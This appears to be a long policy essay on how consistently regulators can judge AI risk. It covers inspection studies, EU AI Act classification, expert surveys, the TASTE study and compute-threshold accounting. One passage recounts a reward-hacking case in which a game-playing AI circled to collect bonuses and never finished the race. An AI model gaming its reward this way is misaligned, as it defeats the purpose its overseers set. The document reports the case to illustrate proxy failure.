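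Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections across the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not keep a thousand regulations in mind, and one said they used about 10% of the state's regulations repeatedly. The American inspectors tended to form an overall impression of a problem and then search for a regulation to cite. Depending on how hard they searched, they might find one, three or none. Each new regulation, written to limit inspectors' discretion, gave them another way to record the same problem. The Australian teams went through all 31 standards together, listed the evidence for and against each, and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

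Rules that fit a case poorly were also enforced inconsistently. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so he let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not. The rule was clear, but its overinclusion made enforcement less consistent because a sensible official did not want to apply it. Lawyers usually describe overinclusion instead as a drawback accepted in exchange for consistency.

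Australian inspectors also had guidance about whose opinion counted. Two inspectors who might never agree on what makes good food could still agree on whether the residents liked the food. An official who has to decide whether an AI model poses an "unreasonable risk" has no equivalent group to ask.

The Australian inspectors agreed closely in their ratings but still missed problems. One standard, for example, required homes to let residents control their own money. Inspectors asked managers how their system worked, looked at some documents, asked residents about problems, and usually reached the same rating. A team that carried out a full audit might have found fraud and given a different, correct rating, which would have lowered the measured reliability. American inspectors often found that homes were getting 10% or more of medications wrong, a problem that the initial Australian visits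 consistently missed.

In New York, by contrast, a protocol told inspectors to judge from a patient's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector also watched the treatment and saw that the sore was getting worse. The protocol's evaluators counted this as a deviation that reduced reliability. Nursing homes could also prepare more easily for detailed protocols. "Give us the rules and we'll play the game" was a common attitude among administrators.

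The comparison also relied on small samples, and the Australian result shows agreement only within each state. Braithwaite and Braithwaite think there were serious inconsistencies between states, and they concede that their conclusion about the two countries may be wrong. Their evidence is mostly about the number of rules, so it does not show that officials would apply one broad standard more consistently than one precise rule. A compute threshold is a single number, so officials applying it would not face the American inspectors' difficulty. They might well face it under a regulation that listed several hundred tests for each AI model.

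### Training inspectors without changing the rules

The Australians had advantages besides the wording of their standards. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Perhaps any set of standards would do well with that much shared preparation. A trial in King County, which includes Seattle, tested a related idea by changing how restaurant inspectors worked with one another while they enforced the same health code.

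The county's food safety inspectors were highly trained, but pairs who saw identical conditions in a kitchen disagreed 60% of the time, according to Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). Starting in 2014, the county randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. They spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague, according to Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho*. Each pair took turns leading inspections, scored violations separately, and later received training based on the results.

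*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) analysed more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out independently. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to reduce the variation between them. According to Stanford Lawyer, most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, which brought them closer to the stricter ones. The county then made peer review standard practice.

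Because the assignment was random, the effect is hard to attribute to anything except peer review. It is less clear whether the inspectors also became more accurate. They may have started to notice hazards they used to miss or to write up trivial ones, and a count of violations cannot show which. Colleagues who talk regularly can also adopt each other's mistakes.

An AI regulator could do something similar by having pairs of officials score the same test transcripts separately and then discuss the differences. This would take a lot of staff time, since the King County inspectors spent one day a week on it for four months. They also had many establishments to practise on, as the county licenses 11,000 food establishments, according to Elias and Ho's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. AI officials would have far fewer models to practise on, and the lessons from one generation might not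 apply to the next.

### Sorting AI systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to sort their own AI systems into written categories. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs independent assessment under EU safety law, or because its use is on a list covering areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Many other systems, including chatbots, have only transparency duties, and the rest are largely unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules, with a compute threshold. A company that gets its duties wrong could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026).

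*AI Act* (2023), an early study by a German team at appliedAI, used drafts of the law to classify 106 systems that companies might use in their ordinary business. It rated 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anything from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases it discusses concern critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where mistakes can do serious harm.

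appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) applied the final text to 628 German startups, classifying each by its riskiest product. The researchers could not place 69 of them, or 11%. For some, the public description left out a necessary fact, such as whether a tool that scans the news also writes summaries. Others depended on the customer. Software that predicts battery failures could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, and a program for planning shifts could become high-risk if it considers employees' characteristics as well as expected customer numbers.

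The two studies used different samples, and reviewers in the later one settled their disagreements by choosing the "most reasonable" category, so the drop from 40% to 11% does not mean that the final law is much clearer than the drafts. The later study also did not measure how much people agree when they work separately. Five language models voted on each product before two human reviewers checked the answer. The reviewers kept the models' category for 89.6% of the startups they could classify, but seeing it first may have influenced them.

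Even so, human review determined whether the Act's strictest duties applied to about one startup in ten. The models' votes put 197 of the 559 classified startups (35%) in the high-risk category. Reviewers moved 49 of those to low-risk and 6 to the category with transparency duties, leaving 142 (25%).

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the final text into an online questionnaire that practitioners could use to classify systems themselves. Two legal experts checked the questionnaire, and 78 employees of a large industrial company tried it. Of the 67 who used it alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether another EU law required an independent assessment of their product, which can depend on the details of 20 separate laws.

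The other 11 employees worked while researchers watched. Several misread the question about banned practices and considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of how it was meant to be used. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire on their own. An engineer who knows the EU's machinery regulation could also confidently give a wrong answer about "safety components", because the AI Act defines the term differently. The researchers did not report how often participants chose the right category, or how often two people would have chosen the same one.

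Participants looked up definitions and examples more than any other kind of help, and got the least from the legal text. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems, with the reasons for each classification. This fits Braithwaite and Braithwaite's observations in nursing homes, where they thought inspectors learned to apply a broad standard largely from stories about particular cases.

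The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines make a system's intended purpose critical to its classification and require the provider to describe that purpose consistently in all its materials. This should help officials classify systems consistently where vague product descriptions were the obstacle. The Commission could measure the improvement by comparing agreement (kappa) among officials who use the guidelines with agreement among those who do not.

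### When a proxy comes apart from its purpose

Officials may keep applying a rule consistently after it has stopped working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy and, as officials and courts enforce it, fails to achieve its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming this would make it try to finish the race. Instead, the program circled to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and never finishing.

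*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a similar problem with American export controls in the 1990s. The government wanted to stop certain countries from buying computers that could help them design missiles and nuclear weapons. It restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by a proxy, how many million theoretical operations a computer could perform per second (MTOPS). In 1991 the limit was 195 MTOPS. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling faster machines commercially, so the rule cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone. The government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, about 436 times the 1991 limit.

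By the late 1990s, raising the limit could no longer solve the problem, because engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, and anyone could buy the parts. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, and throughout this period officials could still agree about which computers exceeded the limit.

Regulators can reduce the risk by stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly checking whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and changing the number quickly when it does not. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They suggest judging a proxy by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether it covers them, and how easily it adapts. These aims can conflict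 because frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan. To limit this uncertainty, Arnold and Bernardo would schedule reviews at fixed intervals and include a purpose clause that restricts how far an agency can extend the law.

But somebody has to notice when the proxy no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, and that takes some of the expert judgment the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing each failed measure with a better one leaves regulators permanently reacting. It recommends instead that they design oversight that can detect when its own measures are failing.

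### Starting with principles

Another response is to put off writing most of the rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mainly with principles, which are broad requirements (for example, that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure"). A rule, by contrast, might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Regulators and outside parties would closely monitor how developers comply with the principles, and regulators would urgently build up their own expertise. Requirements would probably become more specific as safety practices matured.

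A regulator can choose between rules and principles separately for each requirement. For each of nine safety practices, from testing models to preventing misuse, Schuett and colleagues ask how specific requirements should be at most and who should fill in the details. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles work better when a regulator does not yet know which behaviour would best achieve the goal. A regulator might therefore set a fixed deadline for reporting security flaws but leave open what counts as adequate testing.

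Schuett and colleagues base the recommendation on the assumptions that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a reader who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

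One objection to principles is that they let developers decide what the law means. If a company says its testing makes a model "safe and secure", a regulator who disagrees has to show why, usually with less information than the company has. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, so they rely on close oversight to keep developers honest.

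The Australian inspections are some evidence that officials can judge quality without a detailed rulebook. But the inspectors could enter the nursing homes, talk to residents and demand changes, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation even to see their models. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that broad standards lead to "unchecked domination" if the people concerned do not form some kind of community. In frontier AI, the developers would be most likely to dominate, because they have most of the expertise and evidence.

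Regulators who move from principles to rules too early may choose a proxy that soon fails, as the MTOPS limit did. If they wait too long, developers' own interpretations may become the accepted ones. One sign that a principle is ready to become a rule would be that specialists who judge the same models separately already agree on what it requires. If the specialists disagree, a precise rule could still make officials consistent, but only by committing them to one side of an unresolved argument.

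## How far experts agree about the danger of AI

Two specialists may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous for several reasons. They may disagree about facts, as when one expects the model's safeguards to hold and the other expects attackers to get around them. Further testing could settle that dispute. They may disagree about values, expecting the same harm but differing over how much risk is acceptable. Or they may have understood the question differently, with one judging the model with its safeguards and the other without. Clearer wording would remove this last kind of disagreement, but not a disagreement about values.

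### What experts want from thresholds

Experts agree fairly well about what a good threshold would look like. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Most invitees belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were AI researchers outside that network. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the three highest and three lowest averages.

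| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| External parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
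| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

A very low average rating also shows agreement, because it means that most participants rejected the statement. Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by how widely the ratings varied. Participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. The second most divisive question was whether capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities in words, should determine when a company pauses development, and the third was whether models that anyone can download need separate thresholds. A regulator drafting a law would have to decide all three. Participants also had no clear view on whether thresholds should be numerical, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed.

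Some of the disagreement was related to where participants worked. Those from the private sector slightly opposed using compute thresholds to select systems for further scrutiny (−0.17 on average), while everyone else tended to favour it (0.79). Companies would bear much of the cost, so this could be a difference in values or interests. But private-sector participants were also less inclined to agree that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set, which is closer to a question of fact.

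Schuett and colleagues warn that participants may have interpreted key terms differently, which may also have affected the results. The survey defined a capability threshold as covering both a model's abilities and its safeguards, but some practitioners use the term for abilities alone. The survey also did not ask about particular models, so two experts who gave identical answers could still disagree about whether a given model had crossed a threshold.

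### Forecasts of catastrophe

Experts agree much less when they estimate the danger itself. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether argument would bring people closer to agreement. As *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, the participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

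The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Months of argument changed few minds. If a regulator prohibited any activity with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, its decision on AI would depend on which group advised it.

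The organisers had defined these events in advance, so differences in meaning probably explain little of the gap. They also did not ask how much risk is acceptable. The dispute is mainly factual, but nobody can check the facts for decades. In a later project, people worried about AI, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, worked with sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. They expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

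By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

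Those four benchmarks are not enough reason to trust the AI experts' view of catastrophe, because somebody can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how much harm it will do. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a regulator could not use these results to decide whether pessimists or optimists are more trustworthy. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the formula.

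Experts whose forecasts for 2100 differ may still agree about how dangerous a particular model is. Two experts could disagree about whether humanity will survive the century, for example, yet agree that a model released this year cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. Officials deciding on a release mostly need to know how dangerous the model in question is.

### Changing the wording

Experts' estimates also depend on the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and randomly assigned them different versions of some questions. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could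 take over every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers were randomly assigned to one version of the question, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. Most of the 69-year difference therefore seems to come from the wording. Perhaps people think of software when they read "task" and of a surgeon or a nanny when they read "occupation".

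The survey's questions about extinction had a similar problem. Researchers gave a median probability of 5% to AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other researchers estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only one way this could happen, so its median should not be higher. But many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small difference in their views could double the median.

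A regulator who asks only one version of such a question might get a fairly stable answer and mistake it for a stable belief. The easiest safeguard is to randomly split a panel in half and give each half a different wording of the same question. If the halves give very different answers, the regulator should not base a legal limit on either.

### A test of research taste

Surveys ask for opinions about AI in general, but a specialist evaluating a model has to judge a particular body of evidence. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a task closer to that. They measured how well experienced AI safety researchers agreed about which research proposals were better, and whether AI models could predict their preferences. Proposals can be good or bad without being dangerous, so the results apply to judgments of danger only by analogy. The test worked as follows:

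1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them judged each proposal separately.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each person then revised their own scores.
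4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.
5. For the final test, they kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and had scored at least 2 points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Someone choosing between two proposals at random would agree with another person half the time, which makes it easy to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

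| Judgments | Comparisons | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% | 0.06 |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% | −0.02 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Final test | 85 | 77% | 0.54 |

At first, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Even if every pair of proposals had a correct answer, researchers who disagreed this often could have been right at most 76.5% of the time on average.

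Discussion had a limited benefit. It helped to identify the judgments, fewer than one in five, on which a researcher felt sure and people outside the discussion tended to agree. Before discussion, a researcher's strong confidence had not been a clear sign that outsiders would agree. A regulator might therefore write procedures only for the kinds of case where, after discussion, specialists are confident and outsiders agree with them.

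The 77% figure describes cases selected for being clear, so it doesn't show how often safety researchers usually agree. It is also an estimate, because often no single outsider had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted the reasons into categories. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in another 9%, one of them did not know about earlier work. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which is closer to a difference in values. In 11%, the disagreement came from confusing text or uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question.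 In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

Misreading is the easiest of these to fix, and more time might have reduced it. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four minutes to discuss it. Specialists who spend two weeks with a model might agree more often, but they would also have many more chances to notice different things.

### Whether a model can apply expert taste

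A regulator with too few experts to judge every case might hope to have an AI model predict their verdicts. On the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. No other model did clearly better than chance. With little reasoning, Fable 5 scored only 48%, so some of its success depended on extra computation. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way.

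General ability does not seem to make a model good at predicting this group's preferences. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people was not quite even, because the researchers who supplied the labels had first discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. A model that debated with copies of itself might score higher.

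Models were not perfectly consistent either. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, even though their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on it. A regulator could correct for the order effect by running every comparison in both orders. The second fault is more worrying because a developer who noticed it could write documents to exploit it.

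Some research can be scored by its results, such as whether a new training method improves a model. In the same discussion of *TASTE*, its creator expected models to get much better at judging such research, but was unsure whether the skill would carry over to research that is hard to verify. Research proposals like those in *TASTE*, and most judgments about catastrophic danger, can be checked only against other experts' opinions. Training a model to match those opinions more closely would make it better at predicting the views of ten particular people, who at first hardly agreed with one another.

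### Noise between judges and within them

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish "noise", which is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, from bias, which is an average error in one direction. If one evaluator rates every model as more dangerous than a colleague does, the difference is "level noise". If they rank the models differently, because one worries more about biology and the other about hacking, that is "pattern noise". If one person judges the same case differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon, that is "occasion noise".

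*Noise* illustrates the arithmetic with a study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. Overall variation between judges on a given case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Differences in the judges' general severity and differences in how they responded to particular cases each contributed 2.4 years:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²

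Here the pattern noise includes occasion noise, because each judge saw each case only once.

For an AI regulator, level noise is the easier kind to reduce. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of serious harm from three models at 0.2%, 2% and 20%, and another puts it at 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%. They rank the models identically, but with a legal limit of 1%, the first would flag two models and the second only one. The regulator could have both evaluators rate some of the same older models and adjust for the difference. It could also ask them only for rankings, though someone would then have to choose a cutoff in the ranking. Neither remedy would remove pattern noise, and some of that noise may not be error, since an evaluator who worries about biology may know more about it.

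Measuring occasion noise requires the same person to judge the same case again without new evidence. The tournament and TASTE both collected revised judgments, but only after participants had heard other people's arguments. Computer security provides a better example. Specialists rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), answering set questions about each flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 users of the system and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently for common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings.

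The formula is perfectly reliable, so the inconsistency came from the answers people entered. Their answers varied even though the questions were narrower than "how dangerous is this?" and they already knew the system. A procedure in which evaluators fill in a form about an AI model could easily have the same weakness, and a regulator would discover it only by giving the same evaluators the same evidence twice.

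People also disagree about individual outputs from AI models. When Han and colleagues (2024) built *WildGuard*, a program that screens conversations with chatbots, three people labelled each item in its test set. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.7 on whether the chatbot had refused a request, but only about 0.5 on whether its response was harmful. Labellers can mostly see a refusal in the text, but to judge harm they have to consider what a reader might do with the response and decide what counts as harm. Even if they agreed on every label, people might still disagree about how dangerous the whole model is, because it might give harmless answers in almost every conversation and disastrous help in one.

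None of these studies had specialists examine the same AI models separately and then compared which models each specialist flagged as dangerous. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close, but METR starts from the company's own assessment, so its verdicts are not independent. *Noise* recommends a "noise audit", in which many professionals in an organisation judge the same cases without consulting one another. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' quotes for the same case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

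A regulator could run such an audit by having a dozen specialists judge files on 30 past models, then judge some of the files again months later. It would need to remove the models' names, though a specialist might still recognise a famous one. The files would have to contain transcripts as well as scores, or the audit would test only how specialists read somebody else's summary.

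## Compute thresholds

An official can apply a compute threshold without asking any specialist how dangerous a model is. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) think compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure. Most other measures are available only later. A benchmark requires a model to test, and users can be counted only after release, which Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues is too late to catch some dangers.

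Scaling laws link compute to ability by describing how a model's performance improves predictably as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call this relationship the bedrock of compute thresholds. But scaling laws predict general performance, not whether a particular model can help somebody make a weapon.

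### Working out the number

For most language models, engineers use a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, a computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses

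6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens.

An auditor can check the estimate against the hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40% of that speed on average, performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. It would need 52 days to train this model. If the developer's bills show that the cluster ran for six months, the auditor can ask the developer to explain the difference.

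Applying the formula still requires someone who understands the model, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, uses about 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. An official who put all trillion parameters into the formula would get 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. This is an ordinary mistake that a colleague could point out.

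Estimates are also imprecise. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that let developers choose their own method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports between about 0.77 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, about 9% would fall in that range. Officials should agree about nearly all the rest, which is much more agreement than safety researchers reached when they compared research proposals.

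### The EU line and the American lines

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, compares the laws that use compute thresholds. Three American states have enacted frontier AI laws, and all three now use the same threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Additional condition | Can a developer dispute its model's classification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | Yes, by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones |
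| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more | The law provides no procedure for this |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Follow California's definition | As in California |

New York's law originally also required the computation to cost at least $100 million, and it covered models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI rules in different places have converged on similar governance approaches but still differ in which models and companies they cover.

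A model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Officials then have to compare the model's abilities with those of the most advanced models, which takes expert judgment. The threshold therefore determines who has to produce the evidence. In the EU, a developer that has used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a weak model can ask the Commission to exempt it, whereas in California an equally weak model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is still legally a frontier model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

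California's approach is more consistent because officials make fewer judgments. Europe's is probably better at identifying dangerous models, but only if the people who decide on exemptions can tell which models are less dangerous.

### What counts as training

In the worked example, a developer trains a model once, on a fixed set of text. In practice, developers keep changing a model after this first stage, called pretraining, and they often reuse other models. Somebody has to decide which of these operations count toward the threshold.

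President Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data, counted towards a model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning begins to improve a language model's general performance measurably, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training, and they recommend counting it above 15%. SB 53 counts all the fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a developer when the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

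A company might download a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and fine-tune it with another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 22% of the original. California law counts both amounts, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the company would arguably have created a frontier model. Under the European guidelines, it would not normally become responsible for the model, because 22% is below the threshold of one third.

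In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Most of the operations may go into generating attempts, many of which the developer discards, and this raises the question of whether those operations count toward a compute threshold. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on pretraining a model with 200 billion parameters. The model then generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer trains it on 5 trillion of them, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Generating the attempts uses 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and training on them uses 0.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total is 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if generating the attempts counts and 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it doesn't, which puts the model on either side of SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. SB 53 includes computing power used for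 reinforcement learning, and the natural reading is that both generation and training count, but a developer just above the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. The preamble to the EU AI Act lists generating it among the activities that count towards a model's total training compute. The definition in California's SB 53 doesn't mention it, so officials carefully applying the two laws could get different totals for the same model.

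The largest discrepancies come from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. For example, a developer might use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate text with a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> to train, then use 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a smaller model on that text. Even if an official counts the compute used to generate the text, the smaller model's total is only 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this way can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommend that regulators adjust for the reduction. Multiplying the smaller model's total by ten would give 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the EU threshold. They estimate a smaller reduction, 20% to 76%, for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again.

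Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Two versions of a model might share a base that took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, with another 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to fine-tune each version. Counting only one version's history gives 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the merged model. Counting the base once and both rounds of fine-tuning gives 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and adding the two versions' totals gives 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The second count seems the most sensible because it includes every operation once, and a regulator can adopt it as a convention.

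Written conventions can settle most of these disputes, and engineers should be able to apply them consistently. But setting the conventions also takes expert judgment. Whether to multiply a distilled model's compute by ten or by three depends on how much it gained from the larger model, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings.

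Consistency also depends on access to the developer's records. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. An official using the company's logs would have got a different answer from one using published estimates.

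### Capable models below the line

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee later confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. One reply pointed out that the company's most powerful models could still have used more.

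Each Anthropic model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls outside the American states' definition of a frontier model, even if it was among the most capable in the world when it was released. The EU's threshold would cover those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>. The states' exclusion of these models is serious evidence against using the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to identify the most capable models. It is weaker evidence that the threshold misses dangerous ones, since a model can advance the frontier in mathematics without being able to do much harm.

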